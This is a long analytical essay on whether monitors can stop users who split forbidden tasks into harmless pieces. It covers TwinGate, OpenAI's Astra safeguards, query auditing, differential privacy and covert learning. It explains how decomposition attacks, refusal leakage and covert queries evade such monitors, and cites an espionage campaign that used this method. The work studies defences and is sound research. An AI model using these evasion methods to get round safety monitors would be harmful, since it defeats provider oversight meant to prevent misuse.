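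Memory costs money, and one graphics processor holds about six million requests. The system can handle 1,700 requests a second, so at full speed it fills that memory in about an hour. Sun and colleagues reduce the memory needed by merging similar old entries. In a test that spread the pieces of each task as far apart as possible, detection remained effective with a store a quarter the size of the traffic. At that ratio, one processor's memory would cover about four hours. A provider can buy more processors, but an attacker who waits months would outlast most plausible stores, and keeping everyone's requests that long creates a privacy problem.

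### TwinGate's theorems

Sun and colleagues also give two theoretical results, which might look like the guarantee this view otherwise lacks. The first limits how many pieces of one task can stay undetected. If all useful pieces lie within an angle R of the task's own vector, and any two undetected pieces must lie at least an angle r apart, then there is room for at most

n ≤ (2R/r)^d

of them, where d is the number of dimensions in which they can vary and the angles are small.

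The bound is loose. If R equals r and d is 10, it allows 1,024 undetected pieces, but an attack may need only three. It rules out an attack only when R is at most half of r, because then it allows only one piece. It also counts pieces without measuring what they reveal.

The second result estimates how many attempts it takes to find such pieces. If each earlier piece rules out a fraction γ of the candidates for the next one, then the i-th piece takes on the order of 1/(1 − γ)^(i−1) attempts. Because this number grows exponentially, Sun and colleagues call very fine splitting intractable. But with γ at one half, the fifth piece takes about 16 attempts, which a program can make in seconds. The result also assumes that candidates spread evenly over the space and that each earlier piece excludes its share roughly independently. An attacker's candidates need not meet either assumption. The experiments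 are better evidence for TwinGate than the theorems.

### What OpenAI monitors

OpenAI recognises in the Astra card that a user can combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools into a harmful workflow. It says that it assesses cyber risk at the level of whole operations and campaigns, and it describes separate sets of safeguards for conversations and accounts.

Every conversation passes through a two-tier monitor. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a reasoning model classifies the response using a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For higher-risk cases, OpenAI also uses a safeguard that monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and pauses the output if a harmful answer seems imminent.

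An account that reaches a set risk threshold may get deeper automated review and, in some cases, human review. OpenAI looks for patterns as well as violations. Repeated attempts to chain exploits together can count against an account in cybersecurity, as can repeated attempts in biology to get practical help that policy forbids. OpenAI may respond with closer monitoring, stricter blocking, an invitation to apply for trusted access, a suspension or a ban. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier for each of their customers. If a business doesn't, OpenAI presumably sees a single history for all its customers.

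Most of the measurements in the card concern single responses or single conversations. Without the external monitors, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe biology prompts, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of benign prompts answered without undue refusal fell from 98.9% to 97.8%. In another test, automated attackers adjusted their approach over several turns, and OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it resisted all n attempts. For a provider worried about persistent users, this measure is closer to what is needed than an average refusal rate. OpenAI also tested a safeguard that combines safety signals across conversations, but that test used conversations about self-harm and violence.

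Outsiders tested some of these safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that the safeguarded Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of benign ones, down from 99%. Four private firms searched for jailbreaks using a testing interface that showed which safeguard had blocked an attempt, and none found one that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's description of account-level enforcement includes no detection rate, false-positive rate or outside test. In it, OpenAI concedes that such enforcement is a "coarse tool" in a field where the same skills serve attack and defence.

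Counts of blocked activity don't show how much misuse a monitor misses, because missed misuse doesn't appear in the provider's records. In its report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI states that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The figure could rise because the monitor catches a larger share of misuse, because more people attempt it, or because the monitor flags more harmless work. OpenAI acknowledges that the measures can get in the way of benign users.

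At least some field evidence suggests that account histories help. Brown and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on an espionage campaign in which the attackers broke their intrusions into requests that each looked plausible. Anthropic identified and banned the accounts. The case shows that a provider can sometimes recognise a decomposed task in its records, but it does not show how many similar campaigns went unnoticed.

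### What a detection rate leaves open

Suppose that a tester tries n decompositions d₁, …, dₙ on a monitor, and let c(d) be 1 if the monitor catches d and 0 if it doesn't. The test measures

r = (c(d₁) + … + c(dₙ))/n,

while a guarantee concerns

g = the minimum of c(d) over all decompositions d.

A monitor can have a high r even when g = 0. TwinGate's test set contains roughly 870 harmful tasks, a tenth of the total. The monitor's recall was 77%, so it missed about 200 of them, which means g is zero. The estimate of r is accurate to about three percentage points, and testing more tasks of the same kind would make it more precise but could not raise g.

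A perfect score would not show that a monitor is good enough either. Catching all 870 tasks would imply, with 95% confidence, that the monitor misses fewer than about 0.35% of tasks drawn in the same way. But adversaries choose their own decompositions and can reuse any that work.

These scores also don't measure leakage. TwinGate's recall counts a block as a catch even if it comes at the last piece, when the user may already have learned most of what he wanted. On average the first block came at piece 2.65. Two answers are enough to work out Ana's salary, so a block at the third request would be useless. Brown and colleagues aim to flag a user before he finishes his task, but their AUC measures how well the monitor separates users, and a monitor that does this well could still act too late. A fairer test would measure how far the user's beliefs had moved by the time of the block, for example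 with impermissible information leakage.

### Tested defences without proofs

Supporters of trained monitors can reply that much of security rests on defences that nobody has proved secure. For example, no one has proved the security of the Advanced Encryption Standard, which protects bank transfers and most web traffic. People trust it because cryptographers have attacked the published design for more than two decades without finding a practical way to break it. If Glukhov and colleagues' demand for demonstrable guarantees ruled out such evidence, it would also rule out much of the security in use today.

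The comparison is fair, but people came to trust the cipher through a lot of testing. Its design is public and doesn't change, anyone may attack it, and everyone agrees on what would count as breaking it. A provider changes its monitors often, keeps their details private, and has to decide case by case whether a set of answers amounts to harm. TwinGate's tests against an attacker who has the monitor's weights are a step towards the cryptographers' standard, and so is the access that OpenAI gave its four outside firms.

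Providers also point out that they don't depend on any one monitor. OpenAI writes that no single safeguard is enough against determined or adaptive misuse, and combines trained refusals with real-time checks, account-level signals and enforcement. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks. OpenAI trains Astra's biological refusals separately from the classifiers to make their errors less alike. That may not help much when a task is split into pieces, because each piece looks harmless to any safeguard that checks it alone. Account history is the most valuable addition against this kind of misuse because it contains information that the other safeguards lack.

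Account-level enforcement is also the hardest layer for outsiders to test. A jailbreak tester can learn within minutes whether a safeguard blocked a request. To test enforcement, the tester would need ordinary accounts, weeks of realistic activity and reviewers who didn't know which accounts were part of the test. The tester would also need many harmless accounts for comparison, because a provider could catch every test account by suspending everyone who asked about viruses.

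## Can a monitor compute what past answers already reveal?

A trained monitor estimates whether a user behaves like someone assembling a forbidden answer. If it could calculate what past answers already imply, it would not need to estimate, because it could refuse exactly the reply that would complete a protected fact. The four views disagree about this calculation. The undecidability argument implies that it cannot be done in general, a leakage budget requires something close to it, and supporters of trained monitors mostly do without it.

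Database researchers have worked on this problem for five decades, under much easier conditions than a language model provider faces. They know which facts are secret, and their users can ask only what a formal query language allows. A provider is unlikely to manage the calculation if it is too hard even for them. If they have a method that works, we can check which of its conditions a language model would break.

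### Limits on size and overlap

Dobkin and colleagues looked for rules that would spare the monitor the calculation. In their setting, every query returns the total for exactly k people, no two queries may share more than r people, and the user knows l of the values beforehand. To work out a value he does not know, he needs at least

1 + (k − (l + 1))/r queries.

This is because he has to cancel everyone else out of his totals. Any query he uses contains at least k − (l + 1) people besides his target and those he already knows about. He can cancel each of these people only if they also appear in another query, and each further query can include at most r of them.

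Suppose the payroll assistant gives totals only for groups of ten, and any two groups share at most one person. A user who knows nobody's pay needs at least ten totals to isolate a salary, so a monitor can prevent this by stopping him after nine, without looking at any salaries. The minimum falls to nine if he knows his own salary and to five if he knows the salaries of five colleagues. If two groups may share up to five people, the theorem shows only that a user who knows nobody's pay needs at least three totals.

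The bound is not exact. For groups of three that share at most one person it gives three queries, while the best method in the paper takes five. Call seven employees a to g and request the totals

a + b + c, d + e + f, a + d + g, b + e + g, c + f + g.

Added together, the last three totals count g's pay three times and everybody else's once, so subtracting the first two totals leaves three times g's pay. Dobkin and colleagues took the obscurity of such schemes as evidence that it would be hard to tell whether a series of simple queries can expose someone.

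The rules are also rigid. An assistant that reports only on groups of ten can't give the total for a department of nine. Each new kind of statistic needs its own theorem. Medians, for example, don't involve addition, yet Dobkin and colleagues showed that 17 medians over groups of nine are enough to determine somebody's value exactly.

Thuraisingham and her colleagues at MITRE took a more general approach with inference controllers, programs that sat between the user and the database. These applied rules of inference to the requested data, taking account of what the user had already received. They could handle many kinds of facts, but could catch only inferences whose rules someone had entered. Thuraisingham's undecidability theorem also shows that no controller can always be right once the rules are rich enough.

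### Auditing the answers

Instead of applying fixed limits, query auditing calculates what the actual query history reveals. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, distinguish offline auditing, which can only find disclosures in a log after the fact, from online auditing, which can prevent them by checking each query before the database answers it.

Auditing is quick when the queries ask for totals and the values being added could be any number. The monitor writes each query as a row of zeros and ones, with a one for each person included. It then simplifies the rows by adding and subtracting multiples of them, as in solving simultaneous equations. If a fully simplified row has a single non-zero entry, the user can work out that person's salary. Otherwise, he can't work out anyone's exactly. A company of 10,000 people never needs more than 10,000 rows, because the answer to any further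 query could be computed from earlier answers. Checking a new query against them takes a few hundred million steps of arithmetic, which is little work for a computer.

This method can miss leaks when the values are limited. Shmatikov points out that a set of queries may be safe if the values can be any real number but expose people if each value must be 0 or 1. Suppose five employees have answered yes or no to a survey question, and the assistant reports how many people in a group said yes. A user asks about each of the four groups of four that include Eva, and every count is one. If Eva had said no, every trio of the other four employees would contain exactly one yes. But if fewer than two of those four said yes, some trio has no yes, and if two or more did, some trio has at least two, so Eva must have said yes. An auditor that only simplifies rows would have allowed all four counts, because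 the equations also have a solution in which Eva's value is 0 and everyone else's is one third.

With five people, a monitor can check all 32 possible combinations of their yes-or-no values. With sixty, it would have to check more than 10¹⁸, and there is probably no shortcut that always works. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2003) proved in *Auditing Boolean attributes* that auditing totals of yes-or-no values is coNP-complete. Given two data sets that fit every answer but differ on Eva, a monitor can quickly confirm that the user is still uncertain about her value. But a method that always settled the question quickly would also quickly solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method.

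Extending Eva's case shows where the difficulty comes from. Consider the problem of deciding, for any list of trios, whether people could have answered so that each trio contains exactly one yes. This puzzle, known as 1-in-3 satisfiability, is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would again solve that whole family. If Eva is added to every trio and she alone said yes, every group's count is one. The user can then conclude that Eva said yes if and only if the original puzzle has no solution, so an auditor that was always right about Eva would also solve the puzzle.

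*Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (Jonsson and Krokhin, 2008) extended the analysis to every kind of query over a finite set of values and showed that auditing each kind is either quick or coNP-complete. The second half of that result relied on a conjecture about constraint problems, which Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk independently proved in 2017. Small changes in what users may ask can move a system from one category to the other.

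| Queries allowed | Possible values | Auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value in a group | any finite set | quick |
| Lowest value in a group | any finite set | quick |
| Highest and lowest values | 0 or 1 | coNP-complete |
| Total | 0 or 1 | coNP-complete |
| Remainder of the total after division by d | 0 to d − 1 | quick |
| Median | 0 or 1 | coNP-complete |
| Geometric mean | 0 or 1 | quick |
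| Geometric mean | 1 or 2 | coNP-complete |

The form of a query reveals little about how much computation a monitor needs, as the geometric mean shows. If each person's value is 0 or 1, a mean of 0 reveals only that at least one person has a 0. If each value is 1 or 2, the mean reveals how many people have a 2, which is as much information as a total gives.

Checking only for exact disclosure is also a low standard, since a user who has narrowed Ana's salary to two figures has learned a good deal. Jonsson and Krokhin therefore considered an auditor that checks whether the answers leave at most K possible values. For some kinds of query they constructed, a monitor can quickly tell whether the user has narrowed four values to one, but telling whether he has narrowed them to two is coNP-complete.

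A monitor can avoid the difficulty by being cautious. Shmatikov describes a test from Kleinberg and colleagues that takes little computation but is sufficient for safety rather than necessary, so it refuses some safe queries. The monitor looks for a partner for each person, someone who gave the opposite answer and appears in exactly the same queries. If everybody has a partner, swapping any pair's answers would leave all the counts unchanged, so the counts cannot reveal anyone's answer. However, the test depends on people's actual answers. If a database holds only Ana and Ben, the monitor allows a count of the two when they disagreed and refuses it when they agreed, so a refusal discloses that they agreed.

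Richer query languages can make auditing impossible, not just slow. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, note that there may be no procedure for deciding whether two queries differ in a way that isolates one person. For example, if queries select people by running programs, comparing two queries before running them means comparing what two programs do. The monitor could instead run both on the real data and compare the groups they select. But if the programs use people's salaries to choose whom to include, the monitor's decision whether to answer also depends on those secret salaries.

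### What a refusal gives away

Suppose a monitor must keep Ana's salary secret from a user who knows that the best paid of Ana, Ben and Carla earns 64,000. The user asks what the better paid of Ben and Carla earns. If the answer is 64,000, Ana could earn any amount up to that, so the monitor answers. If the answer is lower, Ana must earn 64,000, so the monitor refuses. A user who understands this policy can conclude from the refusal that Ana earns 64,000.

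Shmatikov gives two more examples, which he credits to Kobbi Nissim. In the first, a user learns that three numbers add up to 15, and the monitor refuses to give the largest. Giving the largest would expose an individual number only if it were 5, because then all three would have to be 5. The refusal therefore reveals the whole database. In the second, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the monitor must keep the user from learning any of them to within 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first two, which implies that both are at most 1 or both are at least 99. It then reports that the second and third add up to 50. The second can't be 99 or more, so the first two are at most 1 and the third is between 49 and 50. The monitor fails in the second example because its history includes its answers but not what its refusal implied.

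Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed auditors that decide whether to answer a new query from that query and the past queries and answers, without using the new query's true answer. The user has all this information and could run the auditor himself, so he learns nothing new about the data from a refusal. In the example with Ana, the auditor would refuse because some possible answers about Ben and Carla would expose her, whether or not the real answer was one of them.

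Some auditors already meet this condition. The method of simplifying rows and the limits on overlap use only the lists of people in each query, so both are simulatable as long as the lists don't depend on anything secret. The condition is much more restrictive for yes-or-no data, because any count might turn out to be zero or the size of the whole group, and either would expose everyone in it. A simulatable auditor that tolerates no possible exposure therefore has to refuse every count from the start.

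Such an auditor is useful only if it ignores dangerous answers that are improbable enough. If ten people each independently have an even chance of saying yes or no, the chance that all ten agree is about 0.2%. A provider that accepts this risk can allow the count, but it then relies on an assumption about how the data are distributed. Researchers have kept looking for fixes with fewer drawbacks. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes an auditor that handles mixtures of sums, maxima, minima and deviations and is meant to avoid leaking information through refusals.

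The same leak can occur with a language model. An assistant might say that Ana doesn't earn 52,000 or 58,000 but decline to say whether she earns 64,000. A filter that reads the model's answer can produce this pattern because its decision depends on that answer. A filter that reads only the question and the history avoids the leak if the filter itself doesn't contain the secret. A trained classifier might contain it. If a provider trained one on examples about a secret word, it might refuse questions about lamps and allow questions about boats, which would be a clue to the word. Withholding the answer from a monitor can therefore stop its refusals from leaking information, but it also leaves the monitor with less evidence about what it is releasing.

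### Keeping secrets unprovable

Controlled query evaluation extends auditing from numbers to statements. Joachim Biskup and Piero Bonatti developed its main variants in a series of papers from 2001 onwards. The provider lists the statements that a user must never be able to prove, ψ₁, …, ψₙ. The monitor keeps a log, which begins with everything the provider assumes the user knows and grows with each answer. When the user asks whether φ is true, the refusing version of the monitor declines if, for some i,

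log ∪ {φ} ⊨ ψᵢ or log ∪ {¬φ} ⊨ ψᵢ.

Otherwise it answers truthfully and adds the answer to the log. Because it tests both possible answers, its refusals don't show which one was true.

Suppose the secret is that Ana is getting a bonus, and the user knows that everyone invited to a certain dinner gets one. He asks whether Ana was invited. A "yes" would reveal the secret, so the monitor refuses to answer, even if the true answer is a harmless "no".

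Another version of the monitor answers truthfully unless the truth would prove that at least one of the secrets holds, in which case it lies by giving the opposite answer. It has to protect the statement "ψ₁ or ψ₂ or … or ψₙ" as well as each secret, because otherwise it can face a question where both answers reveal a secret. For example, if the user can already prove that either Ana or Ben is getting a bonus and asks about Ana, "yes" reveals Ana's bonus and "no" proves Ben's. Biskup and Bonatti also combined lying with refusing. The combined monitor lies when only the true answer would imply a secret and refuses when both answers would, so it doesn't need to protect the "or" statement.

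All these versions guarantee that, for each secret, some possible database would have given the user the same replies even though the secret is false in it. This holds even if the user knows the list of potential secrets and how the monitor works. The guarantee requires that the provider has listed every secret and everything relevant the user knows, and that the monitor can check entailment. For statements built from simple facts with "and", "or" and "not", this check is decidable but can be as hard as auditing yes-or-no totals. In full first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists", no algorithm can decide every case.

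The guarantee rules out only proof, so it allows strong suspicion. Suppose 99 of the 100 people at another dinner will get a bonus. The refusing monitor would confirm that Ana was there, because this doesn't prove that she will get one, but a sensible user would then be almost certain that she will.

### Capping what a user believes

Piotr Mardziel and co-authors worked on monitors that limit suspicion directly. Their monitor keeps a probability distribution δ that represents the user's beliefs about a secret. Before answering a query q, it works out what he would believe after each possible answer o, and it replies only if

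δ(s | q = o) ≤ t for every possible secret value s and every possible answer o.

The threshold t is the highest probability the provider lets the user assign to any value of the secret. After a reply, the monitor updates the distribution δ and uses it for the next query. Like a simulatable auditor, it also considers untrue answers when deciding whether to reply, so a refusal reveals nothing new about the secret.

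Suppose Ana's salary is equally likely to be 52,000, 58,000, 64,000 or 70,000, and t is 1/2. The monitor will answer whether she earns more than 61,200, since either answer leaves two equally likely salaries. It will then refuse any question that could separate those two. If the user had first asked whether she earns 52,000, the monitor would have refused, because a "yes" would have revealed her salary. It would have refused even though the true answer is "no", which would have left three possibilities.

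This is stricter than the (k, ε) mechanism of Glukhov and colleagues, which limits an average, so it permits a rare full disclosure. It also requires more calculation. For many queries, exact probabilities take too long to compute, so Mardziel and co-authors calculated upper limits on them. If an upper limit is below t, so is the true probability, and the monitor's only errors are unnecessary refusals. Marco Guarnieri, Srdjan Marinovic and David Basin later applied the idea to databases whose facts are statistically connected, such as illnesses that run in families. They allowed only a form of connection for which the monitor can calculate probabilities quickly.

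Like a leakage budget, this guarantee depends on the prior. Suppose the user's initial probabilities for the four salaries were 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. After learning that Ana earns more than 61,200, he gives 64,000 a probability of 0.6/0.7, or about 86%, while the monitor's record shows 50%. The provider could not detect this error from the query history.

### Spending a privacy budget

Differential privacy needs no prior. A mechanism M, which answers questions about a database with some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

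Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ

for every set S of possible outputs and every pair of databases x and y that differ by one record. (This δ is a small probability, unrelated to the distribution above.) With δ at zero and ε at 0.1, adding or removing Ana's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11. Dwork and Roth warn against a δ as large as one divided by the number of records, because a mechanism could then satisfy the definition by publishing a few people's records in full.

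They illustrate the idea with randomized response, a survey method for embarrassing questions. Each participant flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, he flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People whose true answer is "yes" say so with probability 3/4, and the others say "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true, but the researcher can still estimate how common it is. If 40% say "yes", the estimate is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5, or 30%.

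The randomness is essential. If a deterministic mechanism can give different answers for different databases, it must do so for some pair of databases that differ in only one person's record. A user who knows that the database is one of those two can work out that person's record from the answer. For example, someone who knows nine of the ten salaries in a department can work out the tenth from the exact total.

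The random error has to be large enough to hide one person. If no salary exceeds 100,000 and ε is 1, the standard method changes a payroll total by about 100,000 on average. That is less than 0.02% of a 600 million payroll for 10,000 people, but it makes the total of 612,000 for Ana's department almost useless. Differential privacy therefore suits large populations, but the payroll assistant's users mostly ask about small departments.

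The main advantage for a history monitor is that losses add. If k answers have parameters ε₁, …, ε_k, together they satisfy the definition with parameter ε₁ + … + ε_k. The sum needs no dependence terms like those that made Glukhov and colleagues' theorem loose for the two payroll totals. The definition already covers the worst case for everyone else's records, so the sum still holds when two answers share nine unknown salaries.

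A sharper bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries, but requires allowing a small δ. For 1,000 queries at ε = 0.01, the simple sum is 10, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 22,000. The sharper bound gives about 1.8, or a factor of about 6, with δ at one in a million. No method can avoid a limit. Dwork and Roth describe a "Fundamental Law of Information Recovery", under which overly accurate answers to too many questions "will destroy privacy in a spectacular way".

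These sums cover users who choose each question after reading the last answer, but the standard theorems assume the parameters are fixed in advance. A user who gets a surprising answer may want to use more of the budget on the next question. In 2016, Ryan Rogers, Aaron Roth, Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan introduced privacy filters for this case. A filter is a stopping rule that checks the parameters used so far and the one requested, and halts before the total exceeds the budget. They showed that a running total is enough for the simple sum, even if the user chooses both the questions and the parameters along the way. For the sharper bound, the filter needs somewhat larger constants.

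With a budget of 1, a manager might use 0.5 on a query about the company's total pay, 0.3 on one division and 0.2 on another. The filter then refuses all further queries about pay. It doesn't need to interpret the queries or model the manager's beliefs, and the only history it needs is the total used so far. Because the guarantee applies to the data, the provider can also keep one total for all users, so nobody gains by opening a second account. The drawback is that one manager's questions use up another's budget.

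### What carries over to language models

All these guarantees start from a statement of what is secret. For payroll data, the provider can list every salary Ana might have and protect them all, which specifies the secret without revealing it. This is harder for hazardous knowledge, because a precise statement of a dangerous method discloses the method, and nobody could list all the false alternatives to hide it among. Providers instead describe forbidden subjects in general terms. Such a description can guide a classifier, but it is too imprecise for a theorem prover to test.

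A further obstacle is working out what past answers imply when they are written in prose. Arithmetic is enough to determine what the four counts in the survey example reveal, but what four paragraphs of chemistry reveal depends on which laws, techniques and rules of thumb the reader can supply. A language model can estimate whether some texts imply another, but a monitor that relies on those estimates can detect leaks only with some probability and can't guarantee that it will catch them all.

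Language models also make mistakes, so their answers can contradict each other, a problem database researchers rarely face. The answers in a database's log are consistent because they all follow from one real set of data, but a model may give two different dates for the same event in one conversation. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so Jonsson and Krokhin treat a log that fits no possible data as exposing everything. A monitor that applied controlled query evaluation literally would have to refuse every question after the first contradiction. Some logics tolerate contradictions, but the provider would then have to decide which inferences a real user would still draw.

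Belief-tracking monitors also need a prior, so, like leakage budgets, they have difficulty accounting for users' outside knowledge. Dwork and Roth point out that this problem arises even for a database, since someone who queries government data may work for a large search engine.

Differential privacy does not require a prior, and a provider could apply it to training instead of to individual answers. It also has a property that Dwork and Roth call immunity to post-processing, which means that nobody can weaken the guarantee by doing further computation on the output. If the provider adds enough randomness during training, the guarantee therefore covers the finished model and everything it later writes, for any number of queries and users, and no monitor has to keep a history to preserve it.

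But differential privacy's guarantee covers only single records. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study that finds smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premiums may rise as a result, but this is not a leak under differential privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without his data. Differential privacy is designed to reveal general facts while hiding who contributed to them. Most hazardous knowledge consists of general facts, which a model learns from many documents and would learn equally well if any one were missing.

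The protection fades quickly as the number of records grows, because the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε) for a group of k records. If ε is 0.1 and a fact appears in one training document, removing that document changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.11. If the fact appears in a hundred documents, removing them all could change the probability by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is no protection in practice. Differentially private training might protect a customer's file or a single leaked memo, but not a technique described in every textbook on a subject.

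A developer could try to avoid this by changing what counts as a record. Dwork and Roth stress that what the guarantee means depends on this choice. If all the documents on a dangerous subject count as one record, the model has to behave almost as if it had been trained without them. The developer could achieve this more simply by leaving the documents out, and neither approach would prevent a capable model from working out the same conclusions from the remaining science.

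### A subject small enough to formalise

The database results do carry over if the language model handles only the wording. In a payroll assistant built this way, the model would turn a manager's question into a formal query, an auditor would decide whether to allow it, the database would calculate the answer, and the model would put that answer into a sentence. The model would see only released figures, never the salary table, so no prompt could make it disclose anything else. The system would have the same guarantee as the auditor, with the same conditions about outside knowledge and linked accounts. This arrangement is useful, but it only confirms that databases can be audited.

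A better test would use a subject between payroll data and biology, where the secret is harmless know-how, such as a restaurant's sauce recipe. Researchers could write down the ingredients, the steps and the rules cooks use to infer one from another, then run a monitor that refuses any answer from which the protected steps follow. They would give experienced cooks the histories that the monitor had approved and measure how much of the recipe they could reconstruct, compared with cooks who had seen no answers.

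If the cooks regularly recovered steps that the monitor considered safe, its guarantee would cover what can be inferred from the written rules but not what people who know how to cook can infer. Adding the missing rules and repeating the test would show whether the list ever becomes nearly complete or keeps growing. The case for calculating what a history implies would be much stronger if the list levelled off for recipes and then for harder subjects. If it kept growing even for a sauce, a provider would have little reason to expect a complete set of rules for biology.

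## Does the query history show what the user is learning, and who the user is?

To calculate what past answers imply, a monitor needs a record of them. The record must contain everything the user received, and for most monitors it must also show what the user is trying to learn. Both conditions can fail even if the provider logs every request correctly. Cryptographers have shown that an accurate log may reveal little about a user's aim, and researchers on distributed computing have shown why a provider can't assume that each account is a different person.

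### Hiding a question from the system that answers it

Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian (1989), in *On Hiding Information from an Oracle*, considered a player A who wants to know f(x) but lacks the computing power to find it, and an oracle B that can compute f and will answer any query about it. They called f encryptable if A can turn x into a different query y, get f(y) from B and work out f(x) from the reply, while B cannot infer x from y. B's log then contains y and f(y) but doesn't show what A wanted to know.

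Their main result limits what A can hide from one oracle. As Fortnow and Szegedy restate it in *On the Power of Two-Local Random Reductions*, if A can hide everything about a yes-or-no question except its length, then the problem belongs to the class NP/poly ∩ coNP/poly. Roughly, this means that both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, given one fixed hint for each question length. If an NP-hard problem, such as the puzzle about trios of survey answers, had this property, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. Most complexity theorists consider a collapse of this hierarchy, a series of ever harder classes of problems, unlikely.

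A user with an ordinary computer who needs one provider to solve NP-hard problems therefore can't hide them from it completely. This helps a monitor only a little. The theorem guarantees that B's log reveals something besides the question's length, but that might be a useless detail. It also assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, while a monitor has only as long as the user is willing to wait. Hiding queries from an observer with limited computing power is easier. Since 2009, cryptographers have known how a server can compute on data that stay encrypted throughout, but the server has to cooperate, and a provider that wants to monitor its users can refuse.

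The user can do much more if he has several oracles that don't communicate. For a question x of n bits, he draws some random bits r, uses x and r to form a query qᵢ for each oracle, and combines the replies:

f(x) = φ(x, r, g₁(q₁), …, g_k(q_k)).

Here gᵢ is the function that oracle i computes, and φ is a quick calculation that the user does himself. The hiding condition requires each qᵢ to have the same probability distribution for all questions x of the same length. Anyone who reads a single oracle's log then learns nothing about x except its length.

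Beaver and Feigenbaum proved, without unproven complexity assumptions, that n + 1 oracles are enough for any function, where n is the length of the question in bits. With Kilian and Rogaway, they later reduced the number to n/(c log n) for any positive constant c. For a question of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, the earlier result needs 1,001 oracles and the later one about 100 if c is 1. *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990) shows that two oracles are enough for any yes-or-no function, provided they have never colluded, even before the user arrived. Fortnow and Szegedy showed that two are probably too few for NP-hard problems if each oracle gives one-bit answers without randomness or memory of earlier questions.

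All these schemes depend on keeping the logs apart. Feigenbaum et al. note that in a closely related method, one query reveals nothing about the question except its size, but two queries together may be enough to compute the question. Two providers that pooled their logs might therefore recover a question that neither could recover alone. The user doesn't have to trust the oracles' answers either. Beaver, Feigenbaum and Shoup showed in *Hiding Instances in Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* that, for a very large class of functions, several provers can convince the user that an answer is right without learning what he asked.

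### Learning a function in public

A monitor usually sees a long series of queries, which should reveal more than a single query would. Canetti and Karchmer (2021) studied this case in *Covert Learning*. In their example, a biologist named Alice wants to learn how a molecule's structure affects its activity, but her colleagues can watch all her experiments. She wants to get a good model without letting them learn the model or which features she suspected of affecting activity.

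When a user learns by ordinary methods of choosing queries, anyone who reads the log of queries and answers can learn the same thing. Suppose a machine computes a parity function, which means that it has a hidden selection of positions in a four-bit string and reports 1 if the string has an odd number of ones in those positions, and 0 otherwise. A user who submits 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001 and gets 1, 0, 1 and 0 knows that the selection is the first and third positions, and so does anyone who reads the log. Canetti and Karchmer wrote that, to their knowledge, an observer could learn what the user learns with every existing method of learning from chosen queries.

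A covert learning algorithm has to meet two conditions. One is that the user gets a good result. If L(h) is the error rate of a rule h, then with probability at least 1 − δ he ends up with a rule whose error satisfies

L(h) ≤ the lowest error of any rule in his chosen class + ε.

The other condition, privacy, requires a fast program called the simulator. Given only random examples (inputs nobody chose, with their answers), it must produce fake logs that no fast program can distinguish from real ones. A fast observer of the user's queries then learns nothing that random examples wouldn't also reveal. The simulator isn't given the class of rules the user was considering, so the observer can't learn that from the log either.

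Canetti and Karchmer proved that such algorithms exist for parity functions with some wrong answers and for decision trees of moderate size. Their proofs assume that "learning parity with noise" is hard, meaning that no fast algorithm can find the hidden selection from random strings when some answers are wrong. In the parity result, the share of wrong answers is 1/√n, or 1% for strings of 10,000 bits. The decision tree result needs the stronger assumption that the problem remains hard even for algorithms with far more time. Nobody has proved either assumption, but cryptographers use both.

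Canetti and Karchmer also considered an observer who changes the answers. A user who starts with some genuine examples can either detect the changes or still get a good rule. *Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) extends the theory by spreading the queries over k servers and limiting what the pooled logs of any k − 1 servers can reveal. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to quantum data.

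### Why efficient monitors lack a proof

Canetti and Karchmer saw that their results affect companies that sell access to machine-learning models. These companies monitor queries to catch model extraction, in which a customer uses a model's answers to build a copy. Karchmer later argued that efficient monitors of query distributions cannot provably prevent it. The core of the argument follows from the privacy condition. In the decision-tree result, the simulated log consists of random inputs with their answers, so for any fast monitor,

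Pr[it flags a covert learner] ≤ Pr[it flags a user who sends random inputs] + a negligible amount.

A monitor that flags 1% of harmless users who send random inputs will therefore flag about 1% of covert learners.

Suppose the payroll assistant also tells managers whether an employee qualifies for a bonus. A manager enters answers to 40 yes-or-no questions about the employee, and the assistant applies a confidential decision tree. If managers may enter any combination of answers, one of them could use covert learning to closely approximate the tree while his log looked like a list of random employees. A simple remedy is for the assistant to answer only about people who work at the company. The company could also flag anyone who enters random profiles, though this would catch a human resources officer testing the system.

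A leakage budget, by contrast, doesn't depend on recognising the user's aim. Random examples contain enough information to determine the hidden rule, even if nobody can extract it quickly. A monitor that counts information would therefore stop the covert learner, but it would also stop the human resources officer after the same number of answers. Limits on the number of possible outputs also hold however well the user disguises their purpose.

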